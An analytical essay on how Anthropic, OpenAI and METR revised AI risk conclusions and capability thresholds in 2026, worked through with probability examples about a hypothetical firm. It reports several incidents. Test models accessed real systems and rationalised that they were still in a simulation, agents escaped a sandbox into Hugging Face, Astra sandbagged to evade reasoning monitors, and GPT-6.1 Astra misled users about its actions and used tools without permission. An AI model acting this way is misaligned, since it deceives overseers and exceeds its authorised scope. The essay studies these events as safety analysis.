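The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro both rebutted and undercut one of its claims. Google DeepMind had argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Part of the argument was that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI system would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers rebutted the claim about employees by citing the CrowdStrike outage of July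 2024, when a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone having to hide anything. They also undercut the claim by examining its support, which Google DeepMind had labelled "threat modelling and examples", and finding little more than a short paragraph drawing an analogy. Weak support alone would not have shown that the claim was false. The consequences for Gemini are less clear, because the reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it as research.

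*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a safety case's top claim as unsupported until the developer has either dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. If this rule also applies after release, a credible new objection suspends the conclusion before anyone has shown that the objection is right. Safety teams can't investigate every defeater at once, so the paper also proposes a method for prioritising them.

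The rule is less strict than it looks if the developer alone decides which doubts to accept. Larkfield could meet it by writing "the filter may be vulnerable to new tricks" in its report and carrying on as before. Outsiders could at least see that choice if Larkfield recorded it properly, but *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) says that engineers describe defeaters inconsistently and have no standard for documenting them. The paper proposes a structured card for recording each defeater and how the developer has dealt with it.

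### The burden of proof

Once a trigger has reopened a conclusion, the organisation still has to decide whether the new evidence is strong enough to overturn it. Suppose Larkfield is 95% sure that a later model, L4, is below its capability threshold. The odds are 19 to 1 in favour of "below". Then a customer with no hacking skill uses L4 to break into a hospital's network. This could happen even if L4 were below the threshold, since a few amateurs get lucky, but the analysts judge it five times likelier if L4 is above. They multiply the "above" side of the odds by five:

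19 : 1 becomes 19 : 5

19 / (19 + 5) = 79%

The conclusion still holds by a wide margin if Larkfield's standard is that L4 must be "more likely than not" to be below the threshold, but it no longer holds if the company has to be 95% sure. The analysts agree about the incident and the arithmetic in both cases, so whether this evidence can overturn the conclusion depends only on the burden of proof.

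Under the weaker standard, a single piece of evidence would reopen the conclusion only if it were more than nineteen times as likely if L4 were above the threshold as if it were below. A second, independent incident like the first would also reopen it, since the odds that L4 is below the threshold would then be 19 to 25, a probability of 43%. Under the stricter standard, almost any evidence against the conclusion is enough, because Larkfield started at exactly 95%. If it had started 99% sure, the odds after one incident would be 99 to 5, and it could still be just over 95% sure.

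The standard also determines which disagreements matter. An executive might object that the incident is only twice as likely if L4 is above the threshold, which would make the probability 90% instead of 79%. Both figures meet the weaker standard but not the stricter one, so Larkfield could reach a decision without resolving the disagreement about the incident.

Real rules differ in where they place the burden of proof. Under the EU code, a developer may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin, so unresolved doubt counts against the model. Doubt also counts against the model under OpenAI's practice of treating a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule this out, and it did under Anthropic's older requirement of an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold. By contrast, Anthropic will consider its current threshold for automated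 research met "if we determine" that its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Read literally, this leaves the threshold unmet while the company is undecided.

The standard for reopening a conclusion can be much lower than the standard for overturning it. A fall from 95% to 79% would surely give Larkfield "reasonable grounds" for a review under the EU code, even if the review then confirmed the old conclusion. A company whose reviews usually end that way may simply have a low threshold for starting them, or it may require evidence that hardly any single incident could provide before it overturns a conclusion. Outsiders will struggle to tell which, because none of these rules gives the required confidence as a number.

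## Which conclusions about AI models have been changed, and by what evidence?

Four cases from 2026 show what evidence was enough to change a developer's conclusion. Two concern ratings in Anthropic's Risk Reports, and two concern OpenAI's Astra models.

A rating such as "low" depends on what the model does, whether the safeguards work and whether the tests are reliable, so a problem with any of these can undermine it. Larkfield would have to reconsider its rating of L2 if customers started using the model for break-ins, if the filter stopped working, or if the company learned that the volunteers in the trial had practised on the same thirty networks beforehand. The last discovery would show only that the company knew less about L2 than it had thought.

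### Anthropic's misalignment rating

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings "very low". The rating covers dangers such as a model tampering with safety research, hiding flaws in software or copying itself to computers outside the company's control. By April Anthropic had a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which its staff used heavily and a few customers could try. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) put the risk from this model at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

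Anthropic estimated separately how likely Mythos Preview was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to succeed. It considered the model its best-aligned release to date, but Mythos Preview was also better at getting round restrictions and worked more independently than earlier models. Earlier Claude models had shown no sign of hidden goals in heavy use, which was some reason to expect the same of the next model. That argument had become weaker because Mythos Preview was further ahead of its predecessor than previous releases had been. Anthropic had also found mistakes in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, which it considered tolerable at this level of ability but not for more capable models.

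Anthropic edited the document three days after publishing it. It had first claimed "an achievable path" to keeping risks low. The new version claimed a path only to "significant improvement", and expressed confidence in it only for the kinds of misalignment Anthropic had already found in Mythos Preview. The rating stayed the same. In June Anthropic introduced Mythos 5 and a version for general use, Fable 5, and wrote that its assessment of alignment risk "remains that risk is low". The April wording was "very low", so either the risk rating had already risen or Anthropic was using "low" loosely.

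The evidence behind the August change came from tests of hacking ability. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of one such test. Two days later Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems. An outside tester's environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. The earliest incident dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months, as the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, pointed out in a letter. On 4 August AISI reported another incident from its own testing, in which Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took a series of unauthorised actions.

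All these models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards so that testers could see what they were capable of. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning: the models had been told that their environment was simulated, and they may have explained away signs that it was real. The other was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. According to the congressman's letter, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 correctly worked out that publishing a piece of software would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The design of the tests also contributed, because Claude's instructions said that it had no internet access when it did, and one fictional target had the same name as a real website.

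On 14 August Anthropic raised the rating to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) quotes the explanation in the Risk Report, which cites "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but it raised the rating in case those arguments were wrong.

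Some invented figures show how much difference this can make. Suppose an argument puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 if the argument is sound, and the chance is 20 in 1,000 if it isn't. With a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, the overall risk is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 in 1,000

If an embarrassing incident raises the chance of a flaw to 20%, the risk becomes

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8 in 1,000

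The risk has more than doubled although nobody has refuted any particular step.

The incidents were new evidence about how much Anthropic could miss, so The Next Web draws too sharp a contrast when it concludes that the company raised the rating because of uncertainty and not because of new evidence. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) objects that several steps in Anthropic's argument assume it would notice if a model were behaving dangerously, yet the company hadn't noticed its models entering other people's systems until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Thezvi would choose "low" even after accepting every step, because the whole approach might be mistaken.

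The decision was apparently close. Anthropic had a copy of Mythos 5 check the draft report against internal messages and documents, and the model wrote that the change "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It also found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair, said a fuller discussion would have been worthwhile given more time, and published the report.

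The report covered events up to 15 July, eight days before Anthropic began its search. If Anthropic had applied that cut-off strictly, it could have left the "very low" assessment unchanged until the next report.

Anthropic then paused outside testers' hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. It built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape from a test and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to cut off internet access by default and to state clearly what a model may and may not access, and it planned an independent review with METR. Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly.

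### The contractor filter gap

Anthropic changed a second rating in the August report, for known types of biological and chemical weapons. According to The Next Web, the February rating was also "very low". That rating relied partly on filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic first released models with these filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and judge their answers.

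About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. A software setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so a search of the logs would not have revealed the problem. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that would have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic plans for. Anthropic admitted that such an attacker could probably have got a job testing its models for weaknesses.

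After the discovery, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had typed during the eleven months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 more came from exercises in which people deliberately ask for dangerous help. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations with both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Nobody read the transcripts that Sonnet 5 didn't flag, so this conclusion depends on how well the model picks out dangerous requests.

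Anthropic changed the rating to "low" and applied the change to February as well, explaining that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". By making this correction, which its policy did not require, Anthropic acknowledged that the risk in February was already higher than it had said. It published the correction about four months after the gap ended. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security analyst calls the correction a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

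Anthropic raised the risk rating even though a search had found no misuse, because the discovery of the gap implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The people and procedures that should have found the gap also look after the other safeguards, so the gap is also evidence about how reliable those safeguards are.

Suppose Larkfield's managers are 90% sure that their engineers check safeguards carefully. If so, any one safeguard has a 2% chance of a hidden gap. If the engineers are careless, the chance is 20%. For a typical safeguard, the chance is therefore

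0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

Then someone finds a gap in one of them. This is ten times as likely if the engineers are careless, so the odds that they are careful fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 10, or 47%. For each of the other safeguards, the chance of a hidden gap is now

0.47 × 2% + 0.53 × 20% = 11.5%

The risk has tripled for safeguards that nobody has touched. Whether a criminal used the first gap doesn't affect this calculation, because that depends mostly on whether one happened to find it. If the engineers inspect a second safeguard and find it sound, the managers' confidence in them rises only from 47% to 52%, since even careless engineers get most safeguards right.

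The effect would be smaller if the fault had a cause specific to one platform, but Anthropic had a second failure on the same platforms. In April 2026 an outsider told the company that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get direct access to its models. This access was possible for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview with no biological filter running. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took model weights or customer data.

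### Astra and the Critical threshold

Before August 2026, OpenAI had never placed a model above High for cybersecurity, and it had not yet classified Astra. Two events that summer called its protections into question. One was the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. AI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym used a previously unknown flaw to escape from their sandbox, the closed-off test environment, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Astra was not involved, but the incident was evidence about OpenAI's containment and how its other models behaved.

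Evidence about Astra itself came from separate tests in early August. Astra did well enough on them that OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical capability. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

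Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's first benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but the company worried that some of the answers had been in the model's training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In separate sessions led by experts, it took control of a computer through a well-protected browser when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, 25 days after saying that it might.

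Meanwhile, OpenAI had been changing its safeguards. It admitted that before the Hugging Face incident its monitoring had not covered every training or other run in which a model could use tools. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. From 7 August it monitored Astra whenever the model had access to tools. Under the new rules, staff who receive a top-priority alert are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that the measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face incident.

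In OpenAI's tests of the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test used the hardest ExploitGym tasks and gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. The weak point was the research environment. Anthropic's failures similarly occurred on contractor platforms and in outside tests, where the ordinary protections were off.

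eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's finding that Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works, was substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In tests designed to defeat monitoring, Astra sometimes avoided detection by deliberately performing badly. OpenAI was relying on monitors that read this reasoning, so the change weakened one of its safeguards even as the model's behaviour improved.

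OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient on balance. It initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, and warned other customers that the monitors might interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company had also introduced an alignment test that could block internal use of a model. On 1 September OpenAI declined to give a release date (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026), and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The finding that the model was more dangerous had delayed its release by a few weeks and made the release depend on safeguards.

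### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to follow GPT-6 Astra in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better at finishing difficult tasks without human help. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, so it had some reason to expect another safe release, but it had not published a safety assessment of GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI's researchers found the problem in internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had got worse in two respects. It was more deceptive, and didn't always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It would also continue with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported these findings on 28 September, less than four weeks after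 the release of GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Some of the coverage was harsher. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a model that tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, whereas Jain said it was dishonest with users about its actions. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters story, also traces the decision to concerns that researchers raised during testing. OpenAI said it would work on the safety of later models, which it expected to be even more capable.

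The two faults mattered more because OpenAI had justified releasing GPT-6 Astra by stressing that it respected restrictions and stayed within its authorised scope. GPT-6.1 Astra was worse at staying within scope, so OpenAI could not simply reuse that argument, even if every filter and monitor worked as well as before. The evidence was also easier to act on at this stage, when OpenAI had to give up a launch but did not have to withdraw a product or retract a published conclusion.

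### Tests that no longer register improvement

The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra could still distinguish a worse model from a better one, but some tests of ability no longer can. Suppose volunteers using Larkfield's L5 break into all thirty practice networks, and volunteers using L6 do the same. Both models score thirty, although L6 may need an hour where L5 needed a week. The test is saturated, meaning that models already reach its maximum score, so two models with the same score may still differ in ability.

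In August, Anthropic kept its rating for the risk that its models could automate AI research at "low", but said it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Its evidence included results for Model 2, a model for internal use only. Model 2 was about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general index of ability, with wide error bars. thezvi takes this lead to be roughly a month's progress and probably an underestimate. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic had not put Model 2 through the full set of tests it runs before a release.

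A saturated test hides improvement, and a test whose answers have leaked into training can make a model look more able than it is. OpenAI feared this had happened with Astra's perfect score. Some evaluations had also leaked into Anthropic's training data, as Mythos 5's review of the August report pointed out. Anthropic had promised a sabotage report on every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities". The company must instead show that the model's behaviour and the safeguards keep the risk low, and its own tests in the summer of 2026 had cast doubt on both.

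| | Anthropic: misalignment | Anthropic: known biological and chemical weapons | OpenAI: Astra | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier conclusion | "Very low" in February; "very low, but higher" for Mythos Preview in April | "Very low" in February | Astra unclassified; earlier models no higher than High | No published assessment; release planned for October |
| New evidence | Models entered real systems during tests | 133 million exchanges ran without filters | Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in well-protected software | More deception and more unauthorised action than GPT-6 Astra |
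| What it was about | The models, and Anthropic's ability to notice incidents | The safeguards | The model, after OpenAI replaced a doubtful test | The model |
| Who found it | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure; AISI | Anthropic | OpenAI, with expert assessments | OpenAI's researchers |
| How long it took | About three months to notice the first incident, then three weeks to change the rating | Eleven months until the gap ended, then four to publish the correction | 25 days from "cannot rule out" to a finding | Under four weeks from GPT-6 Astra's release to the announcement |
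| New conclusion | "Low" | "Low", including for February | Critical, with safeguards sufficient for release | Not reliable enough to release |
| What the company did | Paused some tests and training; added monitoring | Searched past exchanges; corrected the February rating | Paused some work; strengthened safeguards; released the model with limits | Shelved the model |

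## When do developers change the threshold instead of the conclusion?

In the cases above, the developers changed their findings but not their standards. Anthropic has also changed its standards. It issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026, and four of them changed a capability threshold or what the company must do when a model crosses one. It rewrote the threshold for automated AI research twice as its models were approaching it. A badly worded threshold does the most damage when models are close to it, but that is also when a company has the most to gain by moving it.

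### The promise to stop

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It replaced this promise with plans for itself and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The same revision introduced a public roadmap of safety goals.

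Anthropic's reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped development while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Neither covers the situation that prompted the change, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic added in April that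 it might also consider pausing in other circumstances, but it hasn't promised to.

As a result of the rewrite, Anthropic no longer has to stop anything when it finds that a model has crossed a threshold, except in those two situations.

### From helping to substituting

On 26 May 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model previously met the threshold if it could significantly help a capable team develop such a weapon. It must now be able to "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts the team would otherwise need. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, which would currently have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must be capable of causing a disaster at least comparable to COVID-19.

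Anthropic's only stated reason is that the new wording will "better track the threat model of concern". The argument is presumably that the shortage of specialists prevents these weapons from being built. If a model cuts the specialist time a project needs from ten months to two, it has helped a great deal. But a team that can't recruit a specialist still can't complete the project, so the new threshold isn't met. The weakness of this argument is that a willing specialist could now work for five such teams in the time one used to need.

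Anthropic's new wording is stricter than it might have been because it compares the team with one that has access only to the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, each new model would be judged against a world where AI had already made specialists less necessary, and the threshold would become harder to reach every year.

### What counts as doubling the pace

Anthropic can meet its automated-research threshold if AI has dramatically accelerated progress, even without a model that could replace its researchers. It defines dramatic acceleration as "double the rate of progress", which is easy to misread.

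Progress in AI multiplies from year to year. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a year and better methods make each unit of it three times as effective:

3 × 3 = 9-fold gain in a year

Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so the gain is squared:

9 × 9 = 81-fold gain in a year

An 18-fold gain, twice the ordinary one, would fall far short of the 81-fold gain required. If computing power still grows only threefold, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years' worth of improvement in methods (3 × 3 × 3).

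Anthropic warns that this is different from doubling its researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how large the difference is. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so extra labour alone brings diminishing returns. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the speed takes nine times the labour. Doubling the labour would raise the yearly gain from 9-fold to only about 14-fold. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, or roughly ten once she allows for the easiest ideas running out. Anthropic's staff have informally estimated their own speed-up from internal models at about twelve times.

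The harder question is what to compare the pace with. Say Larkfield's models improved 9-fold a year over three generations without significant help from AI. Then good ideas become scarcer and chips harder to buy. Without AI, Larkfield's pace would now halve, to a 3-fold gain a year, since two years at that pace give the old 9-fold gain. But its AI systems do so much of the research that the pace stays where it was:

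Without AI: 3-fold a year

With AI: 3 × 3 = 9-fold a year

Needed to meet the threshold: 9 × 9 = 81-fold a year

Larkfield is progressing twice as fast as it would have without AI, but at the same pace as in its own past. Anthropic's threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, and also twice as fast as the fastest extended progress before AI made a significant contribution, so Larkfield has not met it.

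On 8 July 2026, Anthropic settled a case that people discussing the threshold had raised, in which a slowdown from other causes cancels out the help from AI. It explained that if this kept happening, there could be a strong argument for expecting progress to continue at the same pace rather than accelerate. The threshold is meant to catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems speed up the making of their successors. Anthropic had also revised the threshold on 2 April to reflect its intentions better. It called that version's changes mostly clarifications but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold, which its changelog doesn't describe.

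The July reasoning depends on the slowdown lasting. If Larkfield finds a new chip supplier and its pace without AI recovers to 9-fold, the same AI help would produce an 81-fold gain. Anthropic's wording partly allows for this. A doubling counts if the company will "observe or expect" it, so Larkfield could act as soon as it foresaw the recovery. The wording helps less with dangers that don't depend on the overall pace. Larkfield's AI systems are already doing much of its research in the year when progress looks normal, and its staff may already be struggling to check the work.

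### The dispute over a factor of two

The August Risk Report was Anthropic's first under the July wording and covered its models up to 15 July, a week after that wording took effect. In the public version, the company acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

A longer private version gave a different impression. Its central estimate was just below two, and it included the line "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR, which had access to the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. With the 9-fold baseline from Anthropic's example, an acceleration of 1.97 gives a 76-fold gain, compared with 81-fold for an acceleration of 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less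 than two".

The public statement was accurate as a best guess, and Anthropic wrote in the private version that its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But anyone reading "not yet" would have assumed that the threshold was still well off, when the company's own researchers couldn't rule out that they had already reached it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

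On the same day, METR published a broader study of how fast Anthropic was moving by October. A small team had spent eleven weeks examining internal records and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the study found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Its estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models.

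That range is too wide to show whether the true figure is above or below two. Outsiders have even less evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see a single jump followed by progress at the usual rate. The steadier acceleration is visible only when the unreleased models are included. METR (2026) discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

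Cotra concluded the next day that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the study and had not seen the redacted evidence. She argued that the pace had doubled and that AI was probably the main reason it was still that fast. She doesn't need to prove the cause, because Anthropic's wording requires only that it be "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

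Someone could accept METR's central figures and still disagree with her. If 80% of a rise from 1 to 2 came from AI, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, and

2 / 1.2 = 1.67

Progress had then doubled compared with the past, but not compared with what Anthropic would have expected without AI. This is the reverse of Larkfield's case. The calculation may take both the 80% and Anthropic's double comparison too literally, and a somewhat higher estimate of the acceleration would remove the problem. METR's evidence also came largely from tasks with clear answers, while the threshold concerns AI abilities as a whole.

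Anthropic's own position changed within fifteen days. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, which required it to disclose risks to investors. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had determined the threshold was met, and removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

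Anthropic based its November determination on expectations about future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so the determination doesn't settle who was right about July or October. The company did not name the models or say how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not publish them. The determination also did not rely on AI fully replacing Anthropic's researchers. METR (2026) thinks Claude Mythos 5.2 is unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though METR is uncertain, and Anthropic says the model doesn't seem close to replacing its staff.

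### Correction or retreat

Developers who write a threshold years ahead have to guess which ability will matter and how to recognise it. In 2023 Anthropic chose a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger protections. A year later it decided that this ability, at the level it had described, didn't call for them, and made the threshold a trigger for more testing instead. Keeping the original threshold would have meant spending security staff and money on the wrong problem. A company that can't correct its thresholds also has a reason to write vague ones or avoid writing them at all.

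Flaws in a definition also tend to appear when a model is close to meeting it. People had little reason to ask how to treat steady progress sustained by AI until AI was doing much of the research. On this view, the July revision came when people first needed an answer.

The case against such revisions is that a threshold is useful only if the company keeps to it when it becomes inconvenient. The company chose it in advance because it expected later pressure from competitors, investors and staff enthusiastic about a new model. If it can rewrite the threshold under that pressure, it has promised only to do what seems best at the time, which it could have done without a threshold. Every revision may come with a sensible reason, but clever people who want to carry on will usually find one, and may well believe it.

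Anthropic's record since July is some evidence that it did not rewrite the automated-research threshold to avoid meeting it. It declared the threshold met four months later, while trying to attract investors. But the declaration had much smaller consequences for Anthropic than it would have had a year earlier, because the February rewrite had removed the general promise to stop when safeguards were inadequate. Removing that promise, which was separate from the wording of the threshold, looks more serious than any change Anthropic made to the definition of "double".

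### Checks a reader can apply

The timing of a change matters because a company has little to gain from rewriting a standard long before any model comes near it. In May 2025, the same month it first applied its stronger set of protections, Anthropic narrowed their security requirements to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that few employees were capable of stealing a model anyway. The argument may be right, but narrowing a standard just before having to meet it needs a better explanation than changing it years ahead.

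Direction is more informative over several changes than for any one of them. The February, May and July revisions in 2026 each made a threshold harder to reach or weakened what followed from crossing it. Imagine a reader who thinks it equally likely that a company revises honestly or for convenience, and that a company acting for convenience would loosen its rules every time. If honest corrections were as likely to tighten as to loosen, three loosenings in a row would occur one time in eight, so the odds would become 8 to 1 in favour of convenience. Early rules may have been deliberately cautious, though. If honest corrections loosen them four times in five, the chance of three in a row is

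0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51

and the odds are only about 2 to 1. The count also depends on where it starts. Anthropic added its first threshold for AI research in October 2024 and another for weapons development in March 2025, when its models were much weaker.

A company can answer much of this suspicion by still reporting results under the old threshold for a while. If Larkfield's model would have crossed last year's threshold but not this year's, its customers can then decide for themselves which was better. Anthropic's changelog gives reasons for its changes but doesn't reprint the old wording, so readers have to find the earlier version and compare the two.

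In 2026, OpenAI classified Astra under its existing thresholds before it had finished rewriting its Preparedness Framework. This kept the finding comparable with earlier ones, but it meant handling the company's most dangerous model under rules it was already replacing. OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

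Once Anthropic declares its automated-research threshold met, it plans to carry out ambitious security projects, keep comprehensive records of its AI development, and systematically test its models' behaviour. It must also get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, which is one it concludes has crossed the threshold. The November determination did not rest on any existing model. On a literal reading, the threshold can therefore be met while no model counts as highly capable, in which case the outside review is not yet compulsory. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

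## What can outside reviewers and dissenting staff overturn?

In November 2026 METR found that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the automated-research threshold, but only Anthropic could change the August finding that they had not. METR is an external reviewer, a body outside an organisation that examines an assessment and reports its own view. By then it had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year. It accepted the overall conclusion each time but grew less satisfied with the argument for it.

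### Four reviews and four agreements

Anthropic began with a trial run in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes it as practice for obligations the company expected to face later. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. It reasoned that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

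METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted the report's conclusion and most of its reasoning. METR graded each claim on its evidence and logic, and found no flaw serious enough to change the result. Its main objection was that a model might act on a bad motive "instinctively", without writing the motive down, so researchers who read the model's reasoning would find nothing. METR thought this unlikely in Opus 4, given METR's experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. It also suggested that Anthropic say more clearly which evidence was critical, so readers would know which findings would change the conclusion.

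Anthropic revised the report several times while METR was reading drafts. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant problems and seventeen minor ones, and the published version lists three significant and nine minor ones, some of them new. Anthropic also added details about how Opus 4 and 4.1 differed from earlier models. Bowman and colleagues say the drafting and the reviews had wider effects, including training changes meant to make the models' reasoning easier to monitor.

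When a reviewer helps correct a draft, the published review describes the improved document, so readers learn less about the version the company first thought good enough. METR disclosed in its pilot review that both documents had gone through several revisions and that the published report addressed many of the problems METR had raised. In 2026 METR published separate reviews of the original and revised versions and told readers to rely on its review of the original.

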